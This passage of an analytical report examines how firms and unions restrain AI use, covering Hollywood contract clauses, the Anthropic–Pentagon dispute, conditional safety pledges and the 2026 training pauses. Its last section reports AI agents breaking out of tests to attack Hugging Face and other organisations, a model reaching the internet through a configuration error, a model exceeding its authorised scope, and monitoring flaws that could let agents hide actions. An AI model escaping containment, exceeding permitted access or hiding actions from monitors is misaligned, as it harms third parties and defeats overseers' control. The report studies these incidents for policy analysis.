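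The 2026 contract allows damages for a synthetic performer to exceed what a human actor would have earned. This matters because some breaches will go unpunished. If the union can prove only half of them, each award must exceed twice the wages saved to make breaking the rule unprofitable. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, told TheWrap that bargaining and arbitration would take about a month. A studio that has booked a crew and a stage may fear that delay as much as the damages.

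A synthetic performer is easy to notice because it appears on screen in a role the studio hired nobody to play. AI-written text is harder to detect. If an executive retypes a chatbot's outline and sends it to a writer, the writer has little chance of proving where it came from.

A strike is a much heavier penalty than an arbitration award, but unions normally give up the right to strike while a contract is in force. The studios proposed the four-year term, a year longer than usual, for stability, according to SAG-AFTRA's *More AI Protections. Enhanced Scale Compensation. A Path to One Pension* (2026). The unions will therefore have little chance to strike over AI before 2030, however much the technology changes. The ban on using replicas during a strike keeps studios from weakening the threat with copies of the strikers. The writers' guild's summary of the 2026 terms lists no equivalent rule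 against AI-written scripts.

Apart from the 2023 strikes, the largest dispute over AI was in video games. SAG-AFTRA's game performers were on strike from July 2024 to June 2025. They won rules requiring consent and disclosure for digital replicas, and the right to suspend their consent during a strike. The writers' guild has also faced the issue as an employer. When its members ratified their contract in April 2026, staff at its western branch had been on strike for two months, and their demands included AI protections.

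Much less is known about how the film and television clauses work in individual cases, partly because arbitration is usually private. Studio sources told TheWrap that synthetic performers were still hypothetical for them. If so, keeping that promise has cost the studios almost nothing so far, and its survival is weak evidence of what they would do if a synthetic performer could save them millions.

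### Why rival studios may agree on this with a union

If the studios had agreed among themselves not to use synthetic actors, they would have been limiting how they compete, much as the carmakers did with their fluid tanks, and would have risked a case under Section 1 of the Sherman Act. Limits set through collective bargaining are treated differently because antitrust law has two exemptions for labour.

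The statutory exemption comes mainly from the Clayton Act of 1914 and the Norris–LaGuardia Act of 1932. It protects strikes and similar action by a union that pursues its own members' interests and does not combine with businesses. Without the exemption, antitrust law would treat a union as a combination of sellers fixing the price of their work.

The statutory exemption from antitrust law covers what a union does alone, so the courts added a non-statutory exemption for some contracts with employers. In *Meat Cutters v. Jewel Tea* (1965), a grocery chain that wanted to sell meat in the evening challenged an agreement between Chicago's butchers and grocers not to sell fresh meat after 6 p.m. The Supreme Court protected the agreement because, although it restricted when shoppers could buy meat, it was closely tied to butchers' working hours and the union had sought it for its own members. On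 the same day, in *United Mine Workers v. Pennington*, the Court refused to protect an alleged plan by a miners' union and large coal companies to force smaller companies out of business by imposing wages they couldn't afford.

*Brown v. Pro Football* (1996) extended the protection to an agreement among employers that the union had rejected. In 1989, National Football League clubs proposed squads of reserve players who would each earn $1,000 a week. The players' union wanted each player to negotiate his own salary. When the talks deadlocked, the clubs imposed their plan, and 235 players sued. A jury awarded them damages that, tripled under antitrust law, came to more than $30 million.

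The Supreme Court ruled for the clubs by eight votes to one. Justice Breyer wrote that labour law allows employers to bargain as a group and to impose their last offer after a deadlock, and that group bargaining could hardly work if antitrust law then punished them for offering the same terms. He stressed that the clubs' conduct grew out of the bargaining, concerned a subject on which they had to bargain, and involved only the parties to the bargaining. An agreement far enough removed from bargaining could still be illegal. Justice Stevens dissented, arguing that the antitrust exemption was meant to help workers raise their wages and that the clubs were using it to hold wages down.

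By this reasoning, the studios can agree on a common answer to the union's demands on AI, including a joint refusal to pay a Tilly Tax, and then apply the same terms. Their legal position would be much weaker if their executives met without the unions and agreed how much AI each studio could use.

AI companies could not simply copy the arrangement. The antitrust exemption depends on real bargaining over wages, hours and working conditions, and most AI researchers have no union. The companies cannot set one up to cover their own agreement, because US labour law forbids employers to dominate a union and the courts expect a union to act for its members.

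Even a genuine union would have trouble forcing a company to bargain over the most important decisions about AI. In *First National Maintenance v. NLRB* (1981), the Supreme Court held that an employer need not bargain over a decision to close part of its business for economic reasons, even if workers would lose their jobs. Deciding whether to train a larger model, or when to release it, looks more like closing part of a business than like setting pay. Whether a company must bargain before handing research to AI systems is less clear. In 1964 the Court required a company to bargain before replacing its maintenance workers with a contractor's, and researchers could argue that replacing them with a model is similar. But a union could trade away a limit on AI research work for higher pay, and people outside the company who depended on that limit would have no vote.

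### Producers outside the contracts

A company that never signs a union agreement can use AI in any legal way, but the unions forbid their members to work for it. This is a serious penalty for a producer that wants well-known actors or experienced writers. The statutory exemption from antitrust law allows workers to refuse together, whereas AI companies that jointly refused to deal with an outsider would risk an antitrust case.

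Collective bargaining does little to limit a producer that needs neither writers nor actors. A small company in London created the AI-generated character Tilly Norwood. SAG-AFTRA condemned the character in 2025 but had no contract that allowed the union to block it. A streaming service may also buy a finished film from a company that never signed a union contract.

Protection can be weak in a new format, even at companies that belong to the AMPTP. One example is micro-dramas, which are short serials made for phones. According to the Association of Talent Agents, if a studio starts making them on more than an experimental basis, the union may ask to negotiate terms. If the talks fail, the union may publish recommendations for people who negotiate their own contracts.

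Work can also go to companies abroad or to people who accept weaker terms. In 2025 two English-language voice actors in *Zenless Zone Zero*, a game by a Chinese developer, said they had lost their roles after refusing to work without the union's AI protections. The characters stayed in the game with new voices, so losing the actors did the developer little harm.

The outsiders' advantage depends on whether audiences will watch films without human actors, which nobody yet knows. If many people will, the studios will lose viewers to the outsiders and gain less from keeping the limits. The studios will then have a strong reason to demand looser terms in 2030, when there may be fewer working writers and actors to strike against them.

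## Military AI: company limits on autonomous weapons and a customer that objected

In January 2026 the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, decided to buy AI only on terms that allow any lawful use. Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, and the department excluded the company. OpenAI reached an agreement with the department.

### Two earlier promises about weapons

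In June 2018 Google promised not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates international norms. Thousands of its employees had objected to Project Maven, in which the Pentagon used Google's software to analyse drone footage. The promise still allowed other military work, such as cybersecurity. Google dropped the promise in February 2025. Demis Hassabis, who runs the company's AI laboratory, and James Manyika, a senior vice-president, wrote on its blog that countries were competing for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead. They wanted companies and governments with shared values to build AI that supports national security. Google had made the promise alone, so no rival had a right to object when Google dropped it.

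In October 2022, six robot makers, including Boston Dynamics and China's Unitree, pledged not to arm their general-purpose robots or help others do so, and to check customers' intentions when possible. Their open letter included no inspections or penalties, and a buyer can mount a gun on a robot after delivery. Ghost Robotics, an American company that sells four-legged robots to the military, did not sign. A year before the pledge, another firm had displayed one of Ghost's robots with a rifle on its back, so customers who wanted an armed robot already knew of a supplier outside the agreement.

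### The two uses that Anthropic refused

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's AI model Claude since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) uses emails and sworn statements to trace the dispute between Anthropic and the defence department. Anthropic's terms for military customers allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. For a long time the department did not object to these terms. It gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

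That autumn the two sides discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, a department AI platform. The department asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every contract for AI services include the lawful-use clause.

In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), gave a different reason for each refusal. He accepted that fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with no person involved, might one day be vital to national defence, but argued that today's models are too unreliable to power them. He said the department had turned down an offer of joint research to improve them. On surveillance, he argued that the law had fallen behind, because the government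 can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could assemble them into a picture of anyone's life. Better models could therefore remove his objection to autonomous weapons, but they would make the surveillance problem worse.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that many other vendors had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Otherwise he would declare it a supply chain risk, a label normally reserved for suppliers linked to foreign adversaries, or invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the limits. Amodei pointed out that these threats were inconsistent, because the first implied that Claude was a danger and the second that it was essential.

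Anthropic refused on 26 February, the same week it loosened a separate pledge to pause development. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military. He signed the formal designation on 3 March. On 4 March Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Amodei, emailed him that "we are very close here", but they never reached a deal.

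The buyer in this case punished a firm for keeping a limit, whereas buyers in the repeated game between two firms could punish a firm for dropping human review. Suppose a buyer in that game instead takes 3 units of profit per period from any firm that keeps review. Two firms that both keep it then earn 7 each, the same as if both dropped it, so they gain nothing from future cooperation and the pact fails however patient they are. A penalty of 1 would leave the pact possible but raise the discount factor it requires from 0.625 to 0.75.

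### OpenAI's contract and who decides what it forbids

OpenAI reached its agreement with the department on the day Anthropic's deadline expired. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three red lines that it says several other frontier developers generally share: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores. Anthropic's position was therefore close to a common one, but the companies had not promised one another to insist on it.

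The contract allows the department to use OpenAI's system "for all lawful purposes", so how much the red lines restrict the department depends on the other clauses and on what OpenAI can control.

| Limit | Who can tell whether the department keeps it |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's ban on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans | The department, since Anthropic can't see how it uses Claude |
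| OpenAI's cloud servers and safety software | OpenAI, which runs both |
| OpenAI's clause on human control of weapons | The department, which also writes the policy behind the clause |
| OpenAI's clause on domestic surveillance | Mainly the department, which must judge its own intentions |

OpenAI relies most on limits it can enforce. It keeps the model on cloud servers, runs its own safety software there and can update the classifiers that look for forbidden uses. OpenAI engineers with security clearances work alongside the government, and the company can end the contract if the department breaks it. OpenAI argues that this arrangement rules out fully autonomous weapons, because they would need a model installed on the weapon. The argument is convincing for a drone that has lost its radio link. But a model on a server could in principle pick targets and send them to weapons over a network,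 and OpenAI would then depend on its classifiers to detect this use.

Anthropic's ban was broader but much harder to enforce. The company couldn't read the department's prompts, alter a model after delivery or shut it down. If the department had used Claude to direct a weapon, Anthropic would probably have learned of it from a leak or news coverage.

The department accepted an arrangement that gives OpenAI more power to interrupt a military operation than Anthropic ever had. That makes it harder to believe that the department objected to Anthropic mainly because it feared interference. The department could answer that it trusted OpenAI to use this power sparingly because OpenAI had accepted the lawful-use clause.

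The contract's clause on autonomous weapons adds little to existing rules. It stops the department from letting OpenAI's system direct these weapons by itself only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use*, a blog post written in consultation with an expert in national security law, finds that general laws on the use of force still apply, but that only department policy deals with autonomous weapons specifically, so the department sets the specific limits on its own use of them.

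### What Directive 3000.09 requires

That policy is Directive 3000.09, which the department issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

The directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each strike. A commander can exercise judgement beforehand by choosing the weapon, the area it may search, the time it has and the kind of target it may attack. A weapon that can't stay within these limits must end the attack or get input from an operator. Developers must test their weapons under realistic conditions. Senior officials must approve most new types of autonomous weapon before development and again before use, but the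 deputy secretary can waive that review in cases of urgent military need.

These rules preserve human authority over which weapons the military builds and where it sends them, but they don't guarantee it over the decision to attack a particular person or vehicle. Because the directive leaves the meaning of "appropriate" to be decided case by case, an outsider would also have trouble showing that a commander had exercised too little judgement.

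OpenAI says its contract refers to laws and policies as they exist today, so a later change would not loosen the limits. The published wording supports this only in part. The testing requirement cites the directive by date, but the clause on human control mentions "Department policy" without a date. Even if the 2023 directive never changed, it would permit some weapons that attack without a person's approval. OpenAI's red line on directing autonomous weapons is therefore stricter than the clause, and depends on the company's technical controls.

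### Which surveillance counts as intentional

OpenAI's first contract terms on surveillance required the department to obey existing law and ruled out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. Critics found the wording vague, and The Intercept (2026) reported that OpenAI then negotiated additions. From 2 March, the contract also stated that the department would not intentionally use the system for domestic surveillance. The department agreed that this covers deliberate tracking with personal data bought from commercial sources, the practice Amodei had warned about.

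This was a real improvement, but much depends on the words "intentionally" and "deliberate". If analysts search foreign communications and also collect Americans' messages, the department could say it didn't mean to monitor Americans. The contract doesn't cover the department's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, which would need a separate agreement with OpenAI.

### Support from rivals and their staff

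Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in March, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In the California case, 38 people from major AI companies warned that the government's actions would discourage experts from discussing catastrophic misuse. Retired military officers, former judges and technology trade associations also filed briefs for Anthropic.

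OpenAI told the government it should not label Anthropic a supply chain risk, and asked it to offer the same contract terms to every AI company. But OpenAI still signed a deal, so the Department of War had another supplier. Amodei was angry about the deal and called its safeguards "safety theater" in a leaked internal memo. He apologised for the tone in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026).

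If the companies had jointly refused to sell without the two limits, they would have put far more pressure on the department than a legal brief would. Their refusal would also have closely resembled the Indiana dentists' pact to withhold X-rays from insurers. Employees face less antitrust risk when they speak up on their own, but they don't decide what their companies sell.

### Two courts, two laws

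The government had designated Anthropic under two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. One statute, section 3252 of the law governing the armed forces, concerns the risk that an "adversary" might sabotage a national security system. In March, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California suspended that designation and the wider ban. On 27 August, she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims.

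Lin found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it in public. The department documented no concern about Anthropic as a supplier until the dispute became public, and its four-page justification came after Hegseth had announced the decision. The department first warned that Anthropic might switch Claude off during an operation. After Anthropic showed that it could not do this, the government argued that the company might secretly sabotage a future version. Lin stressed that the department was free to choose another supplier, but not to impose these penalties.

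The other statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, covers similar risks from "any person", according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under this law, two to one. The majority held that a supplier can be a risk without hostile intent, and that Claude's training could constrain military operations even if Anthropic never touched the model after delivery. It also concluded that the department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's public statements. The department had skipped steps that the law requires before a designation, but the majority considered this harmless.

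The law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports two pieces of evidence behind the ruling: Claude had refused to answer questions from researchers at one agency, and Anthropic had asserted that a potential operation would violate its terms. Lin's order gives a milder account of what appear to be the same events. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic fixed the problem. An unnamed Anthropic executive had raised questions about a military operation with a software vendor, but Amodei assured the department that the company had no objection. The dissenting judge in Washington thought that the 2018 law, too, required malicious intent.

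National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* notes that the appeals court's interpretation may let the government use the law against any domestic company whose restrictions conflict with the government's operational needs. If so, a supplier that refuses a military use risks losing its sales to other military contractors as well as its own contract.

As of the start of December 2026, both decisions stand. The wider ban is permanently blocked, so civilian agencies can still use Claude and military contractors can use it for unrelated work. The designation under the 2018 law remains in force, and contractors must remove Claude from the department's projects when a contracting officer tells them to. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To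 Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse expects the court to agree to rehear the case, because it has overturned rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

### Whether a supplier should have a say in military use

Elected leaders, unlike Anthropic's executives, answer to voters for how the country fights. Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche made this argument in an April post quoted by the news site MeriTalk, writing that military authority did not belong to "a tech company". There is also a practical problem, because if every supplier wrote its own exceptions, a commander would have to know which model powered each system and what its maker had forbidden. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that the military can't plan around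 a critical system if the vendor reserves control over lawful uses.

Michael feared this kind of dependence. He said Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the department would have to call the company in real time for permission to make an exception. Amodei denies that Anthropic ever wanted a role in operational decisions. The two sides also describe the limits differently. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that Michael told CNBC in November that Anthropic's terms also ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. Lin's order names only the two disputed uses.

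The department's spokesman also said in February that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. If so, Anthropic's limits blocked nothing the department then planned to do, and the department was defending the principle that suppliers don't set such limits. But a government can change its plans, and a written limit would matter most if it did.

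Anthropic's case rests partly on its knowledge of its own product. A company that tests a model every day may know better than a buyer where the model fails, and refusing to sell it for a task it can't do safely is ordinary caution. Anthropic's lawyer told the appeals court that the government could simply not buy Claude if it didn't meet the government's needs, according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

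This argument supports Anthropic's refusal on weapons better than its refusal on surveillance. Anthropic can measure how often Claude misidentifies a target, but it has no special expertise in how much surveillance a democracy should allow. A company can still refuse such work on grounds of conscience, as long as the buyer can go elsewhere. The department could, and Amodei had offered to help it switch. The argument that a private firm should not set military policy is therefore a much stronger reason to end Anthropic's contract than to bar other contractors from using Claude.

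### What the refusal cost Anthropic and what it gained

The lost contract was worth at most $200 million over two years. Amodei says Anthropic had already given up several hundred million dollars by refusing to serve firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. It could therefore probably afford to lose the contract.

The threat to Anthropic's other business was much larger. The company told the California court that the full set of measures would cut its revenue from defence contractors and related clients by 50–100%, and its total 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". More than 100 business customers contacted the company, worried about the ban. One partner with a multi-million-dollar contract switched to a rival's model for non-military work at the Food and Drug Administration.

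Those billions were Anthropic's forecast when it was asking for an injunction, which it got within a month of the ban. Amodei had meanwhile told the public that the designation left the vast majority of customers unaffected. The forecast assumed that the wider ban would also stand, so the two statements partly concern different measures, but each also suited its audience. Anthropic now says the exclusion has cost it billions in missed business, according to *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, a summary of Reuters and Al Jazeera reports in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul. No court has confirmed a figure.

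The refusal also won Anthropic customers, though nobody has published a reliable count. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, reproduces an April order in which the Washington appeals court cited evidence that the company had benefited financially. Amodei had told employees that the public saw them as heroes and that Claude was second in the App Store. In the repeated game, sympathetic customers raise the payoff of a firm that keeps a limit alone. If that payoff rose from 4 to more than 7, the firm would do better to keep the limit even after its rival dropped it.

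Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq on 19 November and raised $81.3 billion, according to Adevărul. It sold the shares for $83 each, and they closed that day at $97.17. Investors evidently thought the company could survive without the Pentagon, but the price doesn't show whether the refusal helped or hurt.

Parts of the government still wanted Anthropic's technology. Within weeks of the designation, White House officials were discussing ways to work with the company on Mythos, its new model for finding software vulnerabilities. Lin's order cites news reports that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, had begun to deploy it. Few suppliers have a product that a customer will seek out while trying to ban the supplier. A company that depended on the Pentagon for most of its sales would have found it much harder to refuse.

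## Promises by single companies to stop, and the clauses that release them

Two days before refusing the Pentagon's terms in February 2026, Anthropic gave up its 2023 promise to hold back dangerous models until it had adequate safeguards. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have made related promises. No rival promised anything in return, so these promises are not pacts, and no rival could complain of a breach. They also carry little antitrust risk, since each company decided alone.

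### What the companies promised

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI worried that the last stage of work on artificial general intelligence (AGI) might become a race with no time for precautions. It defined AGI as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It left the details to case-by-case agreements, but said a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the other project succeeding within two years.

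OpenAI decides whether a rival is close enough and careful enough for this promise to apply. A careless rival in the lead would never trigger it, even though such a rival is the most likely to make others cut corners. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* later cited the clause as part of a structure meant to align the company's incentives with a good outcome. Euronews (2026) reports that the principles OpenAI published in April 2026 omit the promise. The Charter containing it was still on the company's website in June, so it is unclear whether OpenAI considers itself bound.

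Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) restates the company's 2023 pledge "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that keep the risk acceptable. The pledge did not depend on rivals making the same one, but under a footnote, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another frontier developer reached, or was about to reach, a dangerous level of capability without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic also wrote the standards for adequate safeguards and could revise them. In May 2025 it decided that one of its security standards did not have to protect against sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee trying to steal a model, because the models in question did not warrant that protection. The decision may have been sound, but it also made Anthropic's promise easier to keep.

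Version 3.0 of the policy, which Anthropic (2026) announced on 24 February, dropped the pledge. In version 3.4, in force since July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) limits the firm promises of delay to "highly capable" models. These are roughly models that could replace the company's entire research staff at a competitive cost, or that have probably helped to double the pace of AI progress. Anthropic promises to delay such a model in two situations:

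- It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then wait until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument. It will then wait until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

That leaves out the case in which several companies are close together and at least one is careless or secretive. In that case Anthropic would "strongly consider pausing", which is not a promise to pause. In the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, a leader gives up least by being cautious when it is far in front. Anthropic's first promise likewise binds it when it would lose least by waiting, and lapses as competitors catch up.

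OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out which safeguards a dangerous model needs. In April 2025 the company added a clause about competitors' releases. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that "we may adjust our requirements" if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported immediate criticism of the clause. In May 2026 OpenAI still called the framework the foundation of its approach to severe risks. By August it was rewriting the document, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), and it had apparently not published a replacement by the start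 of December.

The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework recommends its safeguards to the whole industry. The company's own adoption of them may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones.

| Promise | What the company undertakes | How rivals affect it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Charter, 2018 | To stop competing and assist another project | It applies only if a careful rival is close to AGI |
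| Anthropic's policy, 2023 to February 2026 | Not to train or deploy without adequate safeguards | Narrow exceptions allow looser safeguards if another developer is reckless |
| Anthropic's policy since February 2026 | To delay highly capable models until the risk is contained | It applies only if Anthropic has a clear lead or all relevant rivals are careful |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, 2025 | To keep the required safeguards | One careless release can loosen them |
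| Google DeepMind's framework, February 2025 | To apply the recommended safeguards | Adoption may depend on what others do |

### How one careless rival can release the rest

In the repeated game between two firms, a firm that keeps human review whatever happens can earn 4 in every period while its rival earns 15. A conditional promise protects the careful firm from being undercut like this, and the threat behind the promise can also make a patient rival more careful.

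The more rivals a company has, the more likely it is that one of them will trigger its release clause. Suppose OpenAI has five competitors, and each has a 10% chance in any year of releasing a high-risk system without proper safeguards. If those chances are independent, the probability that at least one does so is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. OpenAI could then loosen its own requirements, and its weaker safeguards might trigger a similar clause at another company. OpenAI's condition that it stay more protective than the offender would slow this decline, but standards could still fall a long way towards those of the least careful company.

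Whether a company can loosen its safeguards without doing harm depends on the kind of risk. If a rival already sells a model that helps anyone break into computers, an attacker refused by OpenAI can go to the rival, so OpenAI's refusal protects people less than it did. This reasoning doesn't apply to a model that might escape its developer's control, because one company's carelessness adds to the risk from another's. If each of two companies runs a system with a 1% chance of causing a disaster, the combined chance is nearly 2%.

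The clauses also differ in what they require when a company doesn't know what its rivals are doing. OpenAI's safeguards stay in place until it confirms that a rival has released something dangerous. Anthropic's promises of delay begin only when it has clear or strong evidence about its rivals, and it acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell. A company without that information would therefore have to keep its safeguards under OpenAI's wording but wouldn't have to delay under Anthropic's. If every developer adopted Anthropic's wording and none could prove that it was careful, they could all go ahead without breaking a promise.

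Anthropic says developers should make their precautions easy for others to verify. It publishes Risk Reports on its models and has committed to outside review of some of them. It has also promised to make a significant effort to match a competitor's better safeguard if it can do so at similar cost, though it won't necessarily delay a model for that. OpenAI's clause, by contrast, responds to a competitor's bad example.

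### Anthropic's reasons and its critics' answer

Anthropic attributes the change to a collective action problem. In its view, the danger to society depends on what all developers do, so if one stopped while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would determine how fast AI advances. The company that stopped would also be unable to do safety research on the most advanced models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", PC Gamer reports.

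The repeated game supports part of this reasoning, because a firm that will be careful whatever happens gives its rivals no reason to be careful too. But Anthropic also writes in its policy that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen", so it gave up the promise before any rival had forced it to choose between stopping and falling behind. Any developer that believes it is more responsible than the others could make the same argument, and most developers probably believe this.

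A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argued that Anthropic had clearly presented its earlier promise to stop as unconditional. If the company had meant to stop only when others did too, the commenter said, it could have written that. The commenter called the change to a conditional promise "massive". *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, likewise describes the old policy as containing a commitment to pause.

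The critics are right that the old pledge did not wait for others to make the same one, though its footnote already let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival was careless. The change is still large, because the old pledge applied unless Anthropic invoked that exception, whereas the new promises of delay apply only when it has clear or strong evidence about its rivals. A promise to stop is most useful when keeping it hurts, because a company needs no promise to do what already suits it. Anthropic can reply that a promise it would eventually have broken was misleading, and that admitting this early was more honest than waiting for the crisis. That is a fair defence of the new policy, but it also means that outsiders should not have relied on the old one.

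Anthropic can change the policy again if its chief executive and the officer responsible for it propose a revision and the board approves. The board must first consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to represent the company's public mission, but the policy gives the trust no veto over changes. The safety goals in Anthropic's new public roadmaps are not hard commitments either. An outside firm will check about once a year whether the company followed its main procedures. Much like the audits of chemical makers, that review does not cover substantive outcomes.

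California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act binds these companies somewhat more tightly, because it requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. OpenAI and Anthropic both use separate documents for these legal duties, which leaves them freer to revise the promises that go beyond the law.

### The pauses of July to November 2026

Firms do sometimes stop alone, as both companies did more than once in the second half of 2026. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, gives two reasons for slowing down. In July, OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI also had early evidence that its next model, Astra, might have reached "Critical", the highest level of cyber capability in its Preparedness Framework.

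OpenAI paused two weeks of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results, and put its largest frontier training run on hold, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company also moved resources to safety. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, according to its September post *Path to Astra*. The news agency AFP reported that OpenAI began offering GPT-6 Astra to selected customers on 3 September, so the pause did not delay the model's release for long.

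The new monitoring may slow OpenAI more than the pause did. The Next Web reports that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped, and that it now requires monitoring, which uses about 20% more computing, for its most capable training runs. On a fixed set of chips, a run that used to take ten weeks would take twelve. The delay would equal the August pause, but it would recur with every run of that length. Outsiders would also find it much harder to notice if OpenAI quietly stopped monitoring.

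At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests, according to Anadolu Agency. In a post of 31 August, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. It kept releasing new models that autumn.

OpenAI stopped again in September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to reach the internet. The Press Trust of India dates the incident to 20 September and reports that OpenAI halted the affected run. OpenAI then paused other training and testing of its most capable models, and their use with tools. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October, at most 11 days after the incident, with internet access blocked. Before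 resuming, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments and fixed the flaws they found, including one in Brotli, a widely used data compression program.

OpenAI announced the restart only on 23 October, so a rival that had stopped out of solidarity might have kept waiting for three weeks after OpenAI resumed work. A day before the announcement, two outside safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, reported several weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs.

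Meanwhile, OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes the training pause and the decision to withhold this model as steps to meet the company's safety standards. OpenAI could still sell GPT-6 Astra, which must have reduced the loss.

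On 30 November, Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models and moved the start of its next model's training from November to January, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The company is using the extra six weeks to shift technical staff to safety and security work and to build better protections against model theft. It will also wait 14 days before using a newly trained model for research on later ones. Amodei said the delay was proactive and not a response to a particular safety or security risk.

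| Company and date | Trigger | What stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Hugging Face attack and Astra's cyber capability | Some reinforcement learning | Two weeks |
| OpenAI, August | The same | Its largest frontier run | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic, August | Break-ins during its own tests | External cyber evaluations and riskier reinforcement learning | Several weeks for the training |
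| OpenAI, September | A model's unauthorised internet access | Training, testing and tool use of its most capable models | Training resumed on 1 October |
| OpenAI, September | GPT-6.1 Astra exceeded its authorised scope in tests | The model's public release | Past the planned date in October |
| Anthropic, November | No single incident | General release of new frontier models | No end date announced |
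| Anthropic, November | No single incident | Training of its next model | Six weeks, to January |

### Why they stopped

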